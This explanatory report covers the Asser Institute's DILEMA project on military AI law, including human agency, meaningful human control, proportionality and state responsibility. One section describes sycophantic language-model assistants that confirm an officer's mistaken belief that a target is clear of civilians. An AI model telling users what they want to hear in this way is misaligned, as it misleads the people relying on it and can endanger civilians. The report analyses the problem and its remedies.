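# The Asser Institute in The Hague and its DILEMA project on military AI law

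## What are the Asser Institute and the DILEMA project, and how are they tied to REAIM and The Hague?

The T.M.C. Asser Institute is a research centre for international and European law in The Hague, the Dutch city where the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court sit. From September 2020 to December 2024 it ran the DILEMA project (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence). Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, including weapons, surveillance, planning and logistics. The project's lawyers, philosopher and computer scientists studied how these systems change the decisions of the people who work with them, who is responsible under international law when something goes wrong, and whether engineers can build legal limits into the systems. Publications from the project were still coming out in 2026.

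### The institute

The institute was founded in 1965 and is named after Tobias Asser, a Dutch jurist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its staff do research, advise governments, teach postgraduate and professional courses, and coordinate research networks shared by several universities. Its closest university partner is the University of Amsterdam, with which it signed a cooperation agreement in 2020, according to *Asser Institute, a protagonist in advancing international law for achieving sustainable peace*, a profile on The Hague's promotional website.

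The institute's location affects its work because Dutch ministries, embassies, campaign groups and international courts are all close by, and its researchers deal with them regularly. Christophe Paulussen, a senior researcher there, says the researchers help officials with hard legal questions and get a "reality check" in return. Since 2020 the institute has used Dutch government money to help Ukrainian authorities investigate and prosecute international crimes. nonproliferation.eu's *Asser Institute* describes an International Arms Control Law Hub, which is meant to bring ministries and scholars together with bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, also in The Hague. The contacts are often personal, as when the institute and Clingendael, a Dutch think tank on international relations, held a closed discussion on the resilience of international law in September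 2026. The foreign ministry's legal adviser sat on the panel, and the audience of about 70 included ambassadors and municipal staff (Asser Institute, 2026).

These ties give the institute's researchers unusual access. They are also a reason to take some care with claims about the researchers' influence, because the city, the ministry and the institute all benefit from The Hague's reputation as a capital of international law.

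### The project and its team

The Dutch Research Council (NWO), the country's main public funder of science, funded DILEMA through its programme for responsible innovation, under project number MVI.19.017. The project was planned for four years but lasted four years and four months, from 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2024, according to the dates in the Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*.

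Bérénice Boutin, a senior researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, led the DILEMA project. She came to the subject from the law of state responsibility, the rules on when a state answers for a breach of its obligations and with what consequences. Her 2015 doctoral thesis in Amsterdam dealt with how to divide responsibility among states that run a military operation together. With a grant from a German foundation in 2018 and 2019, she extended the question to increasingly autonomous military technology. This background, described in the Asser Institute's *Dr Berenice Boutin*, helps to explain why a project on AI and ethics gave so much room to the responsibility of states.

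In *About the Project*, the Asser Institute set out three questions:

- Why must humans keep control over military technology at all? The team meant to answer this through the notion of human agency, which in DILEMA's use is the human capacity to deliberate, perceive, set goals and decide.
- Where must humans stay involved so that armed forces obey the law and someone remains accountable? This called for a map: which forms and degrees of control, at which stages, over which military functions.
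- How can engineers make sure that a system stays inside the legal and ethical boundaries so identified?

The order makes sense and may be deliberate. Engineers cannot build in a boundary until someone has identified it, and that is hard to do without some account of the human's role. But this order makes the plan fragile, because a vague answer about agency would leave the engineers with little to work from. The institute also promised policy recommendations, technical standards and testing protocols.

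The Asser Institute's *Project Team* lists eight people on the research team, five of whom worked on law: Boutin, Magdalena Pacholska, the doctoral researchers Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock, and Marten Zwanenburg, professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam and the Netherlands Defence Academy. Sadjad Soltanzadeh covered ethics and the philosophy of technology, and Tomasz Żurek covered computer science. Tom van Engers worked across law and computing, as professor of legal knowledge management in Amsterdam and a lead scientist at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. Two more lawyers were associates: Marta Bo, who also works for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Jonathan Kwik of ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research project on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI.

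The European Union funded Pacholska's post separately through a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, with €263,358.72 going to the Asser Institute as host, according to *Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The fellowship was narrower in scope than DILEMA. It covered who can bear international responsibility (individuals, states or both) when military AI contributes to a violation, and how to make that responsibility effective. Pacholska had experience as a military legal adviser and was to draw on DILEMA's ethicist and computer scientists for other expertise. The project description also points to a gap in European policy, as the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI expressly excluded military uses.

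### Weapons, software and the law of war

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an Asser researcher, describes an example from Ukraine in an op-ed that the institute summarised in *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). Around 2024, a swarm of ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. People had chosen the area, and according to the drones' maker, AI identified the targets within it.

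A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and informs or recommends a military decision, which a human must then act on. For example, a program might scan satellite images and mark shapes that look like tanks, after which an analyst checks the marks and a commander decides whether to attack. The best-known case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts get through huge amounts of drone footage. In principle, the human step clearly separates such software from an autonomous weapon, but in practice the separation depends on how much thought goes into that step, and it is small when a commander approves every recommendation within seconds.

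*International humanitarian law* (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how wars are fought, whoever started them. For instance, it forbids soldiers to shoot an enemy who has surrendered. Two of its rules on attacks, *distinction* and *proportionality*, come up constantly in work on military AI. Distinction means that armed forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. They may attack an artillery battery, but not the school across the road unless someone is using it for military purposes. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An army truck in a crowded market is a military objective, but bombing it would still break the law if the bomb would probably kill dozens of shoppers. Commanders must also take *precautions*, which means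 doing what is feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians.

Recognising an object is a different task from applying these rules to it. Software may detect that a man is carrying a rifle, but whether a soldier can lawfully attack him at that moment depends on what the man is doing and who is nearby.

*Meaningful human control* is the demand, common in debates on autonomous weapons, that humans keep real control over the use of force. An operator who knows where a drone will search, for how long and for what kind of target, and who can call it off, has a good deal of control, while someone with ten seconds to click "approve" has very little. Most of the argument is about cases between these two. The DILEMA researchers also came to think the phrase too narrow for decision-support systems.

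### The DILEMA Statement

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of intergovernmental summits that the Dutch government started. In January 2023, a month before the first summit, six members of the DILEMA team (Boutin, Klonowska, Pacholska, Soltanzadeh, Woodcock and Żurek) addressed ten points to international policy-makers in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*.

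Most of the recommendations concern states. The six authors want governments to negotiate about military AI as a whole, not only autonomous weapons, and they single out decision-support systems for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. They also want governments to consider what happens when several AI systems feed into one another. In their view, states already have a duty to ensure that they and private companies under their jurisdiction design AI in line with humanitarian and human rights law. The authors see state responsibility as a way to steer development before harm occurs, as well as to divide blame afterwards.

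Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The six authors would extend this review to AI applications in the targeting process, with further monitoring once the systems are in use. Some of these applications are not weapons in the ordinary sense, because a program that proposes targets does not itself strike anything. The authors also say states should train soldiers, officials and developers to understand the limits of AI and the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without properly checking it.

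There are fewer recommendations for companies. Developers should set a system's goals and parameters, and choose its training data, within legal and moral limits. They should also involve future users, legal advisers and ethicists in the design, which in practice means bringing in outsiders before the important choices are made.

For armed forces the advice is about use:

- Commanders should not hand over to machines any decision that, for legal or moral reasons, requires human judgement.
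- Where AI helps to identify people as targets, humans must have defined precise criteria that match international law.
- Testing should include simulations and exercises with military practitioners before a system goes into active hostilities.
- The thing to assess is the combination of human and machine, by its effect on decisions and on compliance with the law. The authors reject contests over which of the two performs better alone.

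The Statement does not sort its points in this way, which is one of its weaknesses. Only three of the ten points name anyone who should act, industry in one and states in the other two. The rest describe what ought to happen without identifying who should do it. The Statement also includes a rule against delegating certain decisions but does not list them. Work on the project's second question was supposed to produce that list, and in January 2023 the project still had almost two years to run.

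The DILEMA Statement relies on existing law and does not call for a new treaty or a ban on any class of weapon. Latin American and Caribbean states went further the same year in the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapon systems. The two positions are compatible, but a government that did not want a treaty could have accepted nearly everything in the DILEMA Statement.

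### Access to policy-makers

The most direct link to government is a briefing paper that Boutin wrote in 2021, before REAIM, on legal questions about the use of autonomous weapon systems. The Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV), which advises the Dutch government, commissioned the paper for a joint report on autonomous weapons with the country's Advisory Council on International Affairs. Commissioning the paper does not by itself show how much of Boutin's analysis ended up in the report.

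The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Over 2,000 people from 100 countries attended, including foreign ministers. DILEMA organised one of the 35 breakout sessions, on 15 February, about decision-support systems and how humans and machines interact. Boutin moderated, and Klonowska spoke alongside experts from the International Committee of the Red Cross, TNO and the defence company Thales, according to Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023). The session was a small part of the summit, but it had the mix of speakers the project had been aiming for, with a Red Cross policy adviser and a defence-company scientist answering the same questions.

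In November 2023 the project held a public roundtable on how states might govern military AI. According to the Asser Institute's *International Governance of Military AI* (2023), the event was prompted by a decade of slow talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects, and by the emergence of REAIM as another route. Daan Kayser of the Dutch peace organisation PAX reviewed the Geneva negotiations. Boutin spoke on states' existing obligations under international law when they design and acquire military AI, and Machiko Kanetake, then at Utrecht University, spoke on the liability of defence companies. Kanetake has since become the Asser Institute's academic director.

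The Asser Institute also lists a breakout session at the second REAIM summit in 2024 and a workshop with ELSA Lab Defence on 6 and 7 November 2024 about rules of engagement for military AI, the instructions that tell forces when and how they may use force. Boutin coordinated the institute's winter academy on AI and international law, which had editions in 2021 and 2022. Such training may well bring ideas into ministries, but there is little evidence of this that an outsider could check.

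Whether the institute took part in the third REAIM summit, in early 2026, is unclear.

### The Global Commission and the question of influence

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a separate think tank, has a more formal role in REAIM than the Asser Institute, and the two can be confused because both are in The Hague. According to its website, HCSS served as secretariat of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry, which had launched the Commission at the 2023 summit. The Commission, chaired by former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, met in five regions of the world from July 2024 and ended its work in September 2025 with a report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025). The Asser Institute did not run the Commission, and no member of the DILEMA team appears among its commissioners or expert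 advisers.

The title of that report resembles language in DILEMA's work. The Commission wants developers to build ethical and legal compliance into AI from the earliest stages, and Boutin uses the term compliance-by-design for the duty of states to do much the same with their international obligations. The Commission also addresses much more than autonomous weapons, as the DILEMA Statement had urged.

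There are also personal connections. Jeroen van den Hoven, a commissioner who helped draft the report, had written a position paper on AI and international law with Boutin in 2018. Jessica Dorsey, an expert adviser who reviewed the text, had co-written a 2016 study of armed drones with Boutin. Ingvild Bode, another expert adviser, and Tim Sweijs, the scientific adviser, had given DILEMA lectures.

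This makes it likely that people on the Commission knew the project's ideas, but the similarity between the two texts does not show that the project was their source. Engineers and philosophers, including van den Hoven, had been writing about building values into technology for years before DILEMA began. A commission with that background could have arrived at "responsibility by design" without the Asser Institute.

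The Hague goes further on its website, crediting the project with having "helped put AI for military applications on the international agenda". This is hard to believe for autonomous weapons, given the decade of talks in Geneva, but more plausible for decision-support systems, which diplomats had largely ignored and which the DILEMA researchers pressed early. However, van Turennout notes in *AI in the battlefield* that armed forces have been using these systems in Gaza and Ukraine, and those wars are an obvious second cause of the attention to them. The documents do establish that Dutch advisers commissioned Boutin's work and that the project had a place at two summits. The website gives no example of a government changing its position because of DILEMA, which would be much stronger evidence.

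### Since the project ended

The institute has continued to work on the subject with a partly different group. Marta Bo and Taylor Woodcock took part in the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026, which followed a General Assembly resolution. The Asser Institute (2026) reported that Bo welcomed the attention to decision-support systems there as a broadening of the debate. As part of ELSA Lab Defence, Bo and Kwik are also preparing a toolkit for judging whether a military AI system is legally acceptable. In May 2026 Bo and Kwik taught on a short course about military AI that the institute organises with SIPRI, and Zwanenburg and Woodcock taught the session on distinction, precautions and proportionality, according to the programme in the Asser Institute's *Military AI* (2026). Woodcock's more recent research is about the companies that build these systems, which are also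 the subject of a panel that the institute announced for 1 December 2026 in Amsterdam.

The project's two doctoral researchers finished in March 2026. Woodcock, who wrote on how routine use of AI affects legal judgement in targeting, stayed at the institute. Klonowska, who wrote on how armed forces adjust AI models and legal norms together, is now at Sciences Po in Paris. Boutin co-supervised Woodcock's thesis, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Mens-machine-interacties in machine learning* (2026).

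The institute's website lists Boutin as a senior researcher and coordinator of its research on disruptive technologies in peace and security. The profile is undated and still lists Woodcock and Klonowska as current doctoral candidates, so it is at least a few months old. There is no sign of a newer position.

The project's book, *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh, eds., 2026), came out in April 2026 with the institute's own publisher, T.M.C. Asser Press, and is free to read online. It covers autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and the use of AI to enhance human abilities. An earlier title linked to the project, *Decision at the Edge*, does not seem to have been published, and it is unconfirmed whether this was a working title for the same book.

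## What does DILEMA mean by human agency, and why does it find "meaningful human control" too narrow?

The DILEMA team worried that software can weaken human agency, the capacity to deliberate and decide, even when a human formally takes every decision. In its project description, the Asser Institute refers to "subtle ways" in which AI can affect or reduce human agency. Decision-support systems are the clearest case, because a person still makes the decision but may do less of the thinking.

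The researchers differ slightly in how they use the word "agency". Woodcock treats it as something people exercise together, to varying degrees, when they take part in a practice such as military targeting. On this view, an officer's agency depends on training, colleagues and the habits of the service as well as the officer's own reasoning. Outside the project, Bode takes a similar view in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), arguing that people and software share agency when they work together.

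### How advice shapes a decision

In a hypothetical case, a program marks one house in a town as a probable enemy command post, with a confidence score of 90 per cent, and the officer who receives the recommendation has five minutes to decide. The screen shows the house outlined in red, two antennas on the roof and a count of the armed men who went in that morning. The officer has time to check whether the picture fits the label, and it does. The officer approves the strike, and the log will record that a human made the decision.

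With five hours, the same officer can ask for last week's footage, call a unit that knows the street and talk to a legal adviser about the upper floor, where families may be living. The antennas may turn out to belong to a taxi company. But the software still has some influence, because it picked out this house rather than forty others and the officer starts from the idea that it is a command post. An officer who spends the five hours looking for evidence to support that idea may still reach the wrong conclusion, with more documentation behind it.

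According to Woodcock's report of DILEMA's session at the 2023 REAIM summit, Klonowska said that it makes a significant difference whether a user has one, three or five hours to decide. The display matters as well. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher at TNO, compared a system that shows only the action with the highest probability to one that lists the pros and cons of several actions. Users of the second system can be more critical and catch more mistakes, but they have more to read, and van Diggelen accepted that a full explanation may be too long to use.

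Gregor Pavlin of Thales added that it depends on what the software is for. If it only detects objects in satellite images, its output passes through several people who may notice an error. If it proposes what to do, fewer people have a chance to notice an error before an attack.

Automation bias makes the five-minute case worse because, as Bode notes, it grows under the pressure and stress typical of war. Woodcock adds that users look only for information that confirms the output and lose skills they no longer practise. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adds framing effects, where the way a system presents the options changes the choice. All of these writers rely on earlier research in psychology and human factors and did not test officers themselves. That research gives good reason to expect the bias in a military headquarters, but its size there is much less certain.

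### Klonowska's objections to "meaningful human control"

Diplomats have mostly discussed human control over the last step before an attack. A human *in the loop* approves each use of force, a human *on the loop* supervises and can veto it, and with a human *off the loop* the system finds and attacks targets alone. Bode warns that a person placed at the end of the process may be there only for appearance.

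At the panel Klonowska made three objections to using meaningful human control for military AI in general:

- **It assumes human superiority.** The word "control" puts the human above the machine and takes for granted that people are able to control its algorithmic processes. An officer who cannot find out why the program chose the house does not have that ability.
- **It separates human judgement from the machine's influence.** People who talk about control tend to picture someone who judges the situation independently. In practice, Klonowska said, it becomes impossible to tell the two influences apart.
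- **It reduces the matter to yes or no.** Policy-makers treat control as a set of conditions which, once met, settle the question, although the interaction between user and system varies with the circumstances.

The objection about separation is the most convincing. In the example, not even the officer could say afterwards how much the red outline contributed to the belief that this was a command post. A human can at least be asked to exercise control when an autonomous weapon is activated, but a decision-support system may influence its users for weeks before anyone proposes an attack.

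The charge of assuming human superiority is less fair. Many people call for control because they doubt that humans will have it otherwise.

The yes-or-no objection applies better to the slogan than to careful versions of the idea. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and divided the concept into five elements. A commander can have more or less of at least two of them, awareness and weaponeering, which roughly means choosing the right weapon and the right way to use it. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the concept's original authors complains that academics, politicians and campaigners have misunderstood it, and says that it refers to a set of processes and rules, not physical control over a weapon. Understood this way, the concept could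 cover much of what Klonowska wants to discuss as human-machine interaction.

DILEMA also kept the word "control". The Asser Institute says the project's aim was for technologies that assist decisions to "remain under human control". In *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a legal and conceptual analysis, Boutin and Woodcock (2024) find the concept vague and hard to put into practice, but try to fix those problems. They ask what control is for and how it relates to agency and responsibility, and conclude that much more of the effort should come before deployment. The institute circulated a version of the chapter as a research paper in 2022, before the panel.

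The command-post example supports this view. Months before the strike, someone decided which signs would count as evidence of a command post and whether the screen would show civilians, and an officer with five minutes cannot reverse those choices.

### Can a regulator check agency?

Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had defended these concepts just before Klonowska spoke. According to Woodcock, Davison said that such ideas matter, whether people call them control or agency, because they tie the debate to people's legal and ethical duties in war. This is a good answer to the objection about separation. Even if nobody can separate the officer's thinking from the software's influence, the officer, not the software, still has a legal duty to verify the target. Davison did not choose between control and agency, so the two speakers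 disagreed less than the talk of objections suggests.

Agency alone gives a regulator very little to check. An inspector cannot observe whether an officer really deliberated, and the definitions differ even within the project. The conditions under which the officer worked are easier to inspect, and the panel named several of them:

- whether the user had time to think about the output, and the information that the legal judgement requires;
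- whether the user cross-checked it against something other than the machine's output;
- whether the armed force had tested the system and understood its limits;
- whether the user could explain how the system reached its recommendation.

A regulator could also use exercises to measure, for example, how often officers reject recommendations that the testers know to be wrong. Van Diggelen said that metrics exist for how people interact with a system, including how they learn to work with it over time, and wanted testers to examine the person and the software together. When someone in the audience asked about certifying the two as a unit, Pavlin said this would be difficult because testers would have to try a system in almost every possible situation to show that it is correct in 99.9 per cent of cases. That is a huge task once the system recommends courses of action.

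Davison asked whether humanitarian law in effect sets a speed limit for these systems, and left the question open. Nobody on the panel proposed a threshold, such as a minimum time between recommendation and attack.

A rule about human control could include all of these conditions too. The practical advantage of "agency" is that it leads regulators to examine screens, staffing and time pressure well before an attack. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) has since offered a toolkit of best practices for policy-makers, developers and users. This suggests that the idea can guide practical work, although the toolkit is not yet a legal standard that a state could fail to meet.

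### Woodcock on proportionality

Woodcock applied the idea of agency to the proportionality rule in a 2023 paper. The Asser Institute's *Asser SSRN research paper series* lists it as forthcoming in *Global Society*. In this legal argument, Woodcock assumes for the sake of discussion that engineers could build software that assesses proportionality, and asks whether a commander should use it.

The argument starts from a distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and anyone with a speedometer can apply it. Proportionality works more like a standard, because no unit measures both civilian harm and military advantage, so a commander must decide what counts as "excessive". Suppose destroying a bridge would delay an enemy brigade for two days and probably kill four civilians. The commander has to judge before the attack, with the information reasonably available, whether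 those deaths would be excessive, and others will later ask what a reasonable commander would have done.

According to Woodcock, this judgement is qualitative, depends on the context of the particular attack, and involves placing a value on human life. A program that labels an attack "proportionate" instead compares the case with patterns in its training data, so it treats the bridge as one of a group of more or less similar cases. It also puts numbers on a comparison between things that have no common measure. And it cannot value life, an ability Woodcock connects with being sentient and mortal. Woodcock concludes that such programs are not fit for purpose, and that a commander who relied on one would be making a different kind of assessment from the one the law requires.

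Woodcock is less strict about software that only supplies information, but thinks it can shape the decision too. A program that estimates how many civilians are in a market, for example, may miss people under the awnings if its training images came from another region. It may also leave out some civilians if it learned from past operations in which analysts treated any man with a rifle as a fighter. The commander sees only the total and may carefully weigh a wrong number against the military advantage.

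The point about context is the most vulnerable to technical progress. Woodcock relies partly on a 2018 critique of deep learning, and AI models have since become far better at handling unfamiliar situations. Armed forces also already use software to produce numerical estimates of collateral damage. Woodcock acknowledges this but does not accept that such an estimate can settle whether the damage is excessive.

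The point about valuing life depends on whether humanitarian law requires a certain quality of human reasoning as well as an acceptable result, not on how good the software is. Lawyers disagree about that requirement, and the people in the market would presumably care more about the result.

### The thesis

Woodcock defended a doctoral thesis on the wider subject, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (Woodcock 2026), on 25 March 2026. Its method is again legal and theoretical, and none of its eleven chapters is devoted to interviews or experiments. The thesis treats international law as a practice that commanders and legal advisers give meaning to as they interpret it. It examines the use of machine learning to produce targets, detect civilians and analyse how civilians behave. The full text is under embargo until March 2028.

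The abstract of *Human-machine (learning) interactions* names three ways in which machine learning can change legal assessments. It can alter how people understand the facts, because a feature that is statistically useful to a model may have no legal relevance. It can bring numerical thinking into standards that call for qualitative judgement, as when people begin to treat a score of 90 per cent as the answer to a legal question. It can also shift the legal categories themselves, because people who use a model that repeatedly sorts others into "civilian" and "target" may come to define each word by what is statistically typical of that group.

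In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, Woodcock explained how the errors of machine learning systems may come to count as reasonable mistakes. A commander who attacks the wrong target by mistake has not necessarily broken the law if the decision was reasonable given the available information. Machine learning always has a margin of error, and the commander cannot foresee the particular case in which the system will fail. If a system is wrong about one person in twenty, a thousand recommendations will contain about fifty errors, and each may look excusable when someone investigates it separately.

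A commander who knows the error rate can foresee that some recommendations will be wrong, even without knowing which, so acting on them without further checks is arguably unreasonable. It is uncertain whether military investigators and courts would agree.

Woodcock advises commanders to preserve "space to hesitate", meaning time for experience, intuition and values to affect the decision. Woodcock argues convincingly in the thesis that AI can take away this time. A natural next step would be to study, through interviews and observation, how often this happens in real headquarters.

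### Who performs better?

Supporters of military AI often argue that machines are faster and more accurate than soldiers and would therefore help armed forces obey the law. Klonowska and Woodcock reject this comparison in a chapter for the DILEMA book, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025). The chapter critiques arguments in the legal debate and does not measure performance. They object that comparing humans with machines leaves out what happens when the two work together, because using AI changes how targeting is done. They also think that the usual figures for speed and accuracy create misleading expectations, and that claims of machine superiority help states justify large investments.

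The interview with the University of Amsterdam gives an example of the problem with accuracy. An image classifier was very successful at distinguishing wolves from dogs, but it turned out to be using the snow in the background. Its score on the test photographs would not have predicted how well it would do in a green field. At the REAIM panel, Klonowska had already asked whether people compare a targeting system's accuracy with that of "a human with a gun, or something else".

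The best case for comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers starts from how badly humans can behave in war. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, points out that critics who say these weapons cannot obey humanitarian law assume that soldiers reliably do. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and some commit atrocities. If a machine would kill fewer civilians in the same battle, refusing to make the comparison would lead to more civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, oppose Heller's conclusions but credit Heller with recognizing that the people who fight are "cognitively and morally flawed".

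Klonowska and Woodcock can reasonably object to comparing a machine alone with a human alone, because a decision-support system never works alone. That objection applies less to comparing a headquarters that uses the system with a similar one that does not. An army deciding whether to buy the software needs this second comparison, as does anyone who wants to know whether the software endangers civilians. It would have to measure wrong attacks and time spent on verification as well as speed. It would also fit the DILEMA Statement, which says states should assess the human and the machine in combination.

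In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons outperform humans. The law of war permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not oblige them to, so a human can hold back where the law would allow killing. Wood and colleagues rightly warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not automatically apply to another. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument would apply to decision-support software only if the software made officers less likely to hold back, which is possible but needs evidence.

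### Assistants that tell users what they want to hear

Kwik's 2025 article on "digital yes-men" is about sycophancy, the tendency of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to agree with their users. In an example from the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), an AI assistant tells an officer that a military objective is clear of civilians, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The institute describes the article as an analysis of causes, dangers and remedies, and mentions no trial with military users.

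The cause is the models' training. They learn from human language, which is mostly polite and affirming, and the people who rate their answers score them higher when they match the raters' own beliefs.

Sycophancy and automation bias are separate problems, but they can reinforce each other. Suppose an officer suspects a building is empty and asks an AI assistant to confirm it. The assistant agrees because the officer seemed to expect it, and the officer trusts the answer because it came from a computer. The officer then mistakes a repetition of their own guess for independent evidence. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not prevent this error, because the officer already makes that decision.

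The problem is becoming more urgent as armed forces adopt such tools. The Dutch army is developing its own language model, DefGPT, to help its operators in wartime. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) described the Pentagon as rushing to deploy similar tools, despite research suggesting that they can undermine human thought and communication.

Kwik proposes technical changes and training for users. Developers can train models on conversations in which someone corrects a false assumption, and can penalise wrong answers that agree with the user. Armed forces can teach officers to avoid wording that invites agreement, for example by asking "who is in the building?" instead of "the building is empty, isn't it?" Both remedies seem sensible but incomplete. Developers can penalise a wrong answer only if they know the right one, which is hard to establish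 for many battlefield questions. Officers would have to remember the neutral wording when they are tired, in a hurry and hoping for a particular answer.

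## Who answers when military AI breaks the law?

Suppose the house marked as a command post was only a taxi office, and the strike killed several drivers. A prosecutor would ask whether the officer who approved it, or anyone else, committed a crime. The victims' government might instead ask whether the attacking state broke its own obligations and what it now owes. Most legal writing on autonomous weapons has dealt with individual criminal responsibility, but Boutin and Pacholska examined the responsibility of states.

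### Breach and attribution

A state is responsible under international law if conduct breaches one of the state's obligations and counts as the state's own. Lawyers use *attribution* to mean treating a person's conduct as the state's, which is always necessary because a state can act only through people.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001 in its Articles on State Responsibility. Three of them matter most here:

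- Article 4 covers the organs of the state. Soldiers are organs, and so are the officials who decide which systems the army will use.
- Article 7 keeps the state responsible when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.
- Article 8 covers people who are not organs but act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

Holding a state responsible does not require proof that an officer meant to kill civilians, unless the obligation itself includes a mental element, as the prohibition of genocide does. Convicting an individual of most war crimes does require proof of intent or something close to it. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make reparation.

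### Boutin's four cases

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, published online by the *Leiden Journal of International Law* in 2022, Boutin notes that the Commission wrote only about the conduct of human beings, alone or in groups. Boutin concludes that there is no state responsibility without human conduct. More controversially, Boutin also argues that this conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it.

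This premise is hard to apply to AI. An operator may formally supervise a system without any real ability to influence it, because the system is too fast or too opaque, or because of automation bias. Boutin thinks there is then a strong argument that the operator's "conduct" did not produce the result. But people also developed the system, bought it and planned its use, and those choices are human conduct too. Boutin applies this reasoning to four cases.

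In the simplest case, the operator has direct and genuine control. A soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid while looking at the scene. The soldier's own acts contribute to the outcome, and those acts count as the state's under Article 4.

An air defence system in automatic mode is different because it identifies incoming threats and fires at them within set limits. Operators may be able to abort an attack, but they have so little time and such a poor picture of the situation that Boutin treats the override as meaningless. The relevant conduct is that of the military or political decision-makers who deployed the system, activated it and defined when it could fire. They too are state organs under Article 4.

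Boutin's answer is less definite for systems that recommend targets for a human to approve, as in the taxi-office example, because it depends on how much control the operator had. An officer with five hours, other sources and a legal adviser probably had enough control for the officer's own decision to count. If the officer had only five minutes and one screen, Boutin would look to the people in the chain of command who adopted the system, because they could ask about its limits and decide how much human control it needed. The legal basis is Article 4 in both cases.

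The last case is hypothetical. If people came to regard advanced AI as an independent and perhaps sentient entity that develops beyond human control, its link to human conduct might be too weak for attribution. Boutin suggests that lawyers could then use Article 8 to treat the AI itself as an agent acting on the state's instructions or under its control, and that Article 7 might cover behaviour that went beyond those instructions. But Boutin dislikes this solution and would prefer states to preserve the role of humans, because treating AI as an agent supports the idea that machines can have moral agency or legal personality.

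Boutin concludes that states face no "responsibility gap". The phrase comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, who argued that learning machines will make harmful mistakes that nobody can trace to a developer or user. Boutin argues that, for states, the relevant conduct has only moved from the operators to those who decide to adopt and deploy military AI.

### Does attribution need a cause?

In all three cases involving existing kinds of technology, Boutin attributes the conduct to the same state under Article 4. Only the person who links the conduct to the state changes, which raises the question of whether it was necessary to look for that person.

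Several scholars whom Boutin cites think that everything a state's armed forces do in their official capacity is the state's act, with or without AI. Boutin answers that they assume there was human conduct in the first place, which is what has to be shown.

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, gives the fullest reply to Boutin. She went back to the reports of Roberto Ago, on which the Commission based its attribution rules. Ago called attribution a "normative" operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. The Commission's later commentary also separates attribution from mere factual causation. On this reading, attribution depends on whether people were performing a function of the state when they acted. If soldiers launch an attack, the attack is attributed to the state, including whatever the weapon then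 does.

Gaeta also finds an inconsistency in Boutin's argument. Boutin accepts that the decision to deploy an air-defence system is a sufficient cause of what the system later does. By that standard, the decision to deploy a far more independent machine should be sufficient too, and Boutin gives no clear reason why it would not be. On a technical point, Gaeta adds that Boutin cannot combine Article 7 with Article 8, because Article 7 applies only to persons whose conduct is already attributable under Articles 4 to 6.

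Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also supports Gaeta's position. It makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some commentators think this includes acts that soldiers commit as private individuals, which would make it broader than the Commission's rules.

Gaeta reads the hypothetical case more broadly than Boutin wrote it, to cover any intelligent weapon that operates without the possibility of intervention. Boutin meant something much more speculative, and would treat a weapon that acts alone after activation the same way as automatic air defence. So the two disagree about very few weapons that an army could buy.

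Gaeta has the better legal argument. An attack that soldiers launch is human conduct, even if they cannot predict where it will end. Boutin's premise is stronger when nobody launches anything, such as if a stored drone took off because of a software fault. A claimant would then have to point to something people failed to do, and Gaeta acknowledges that causation is a real difficulty with omissions.

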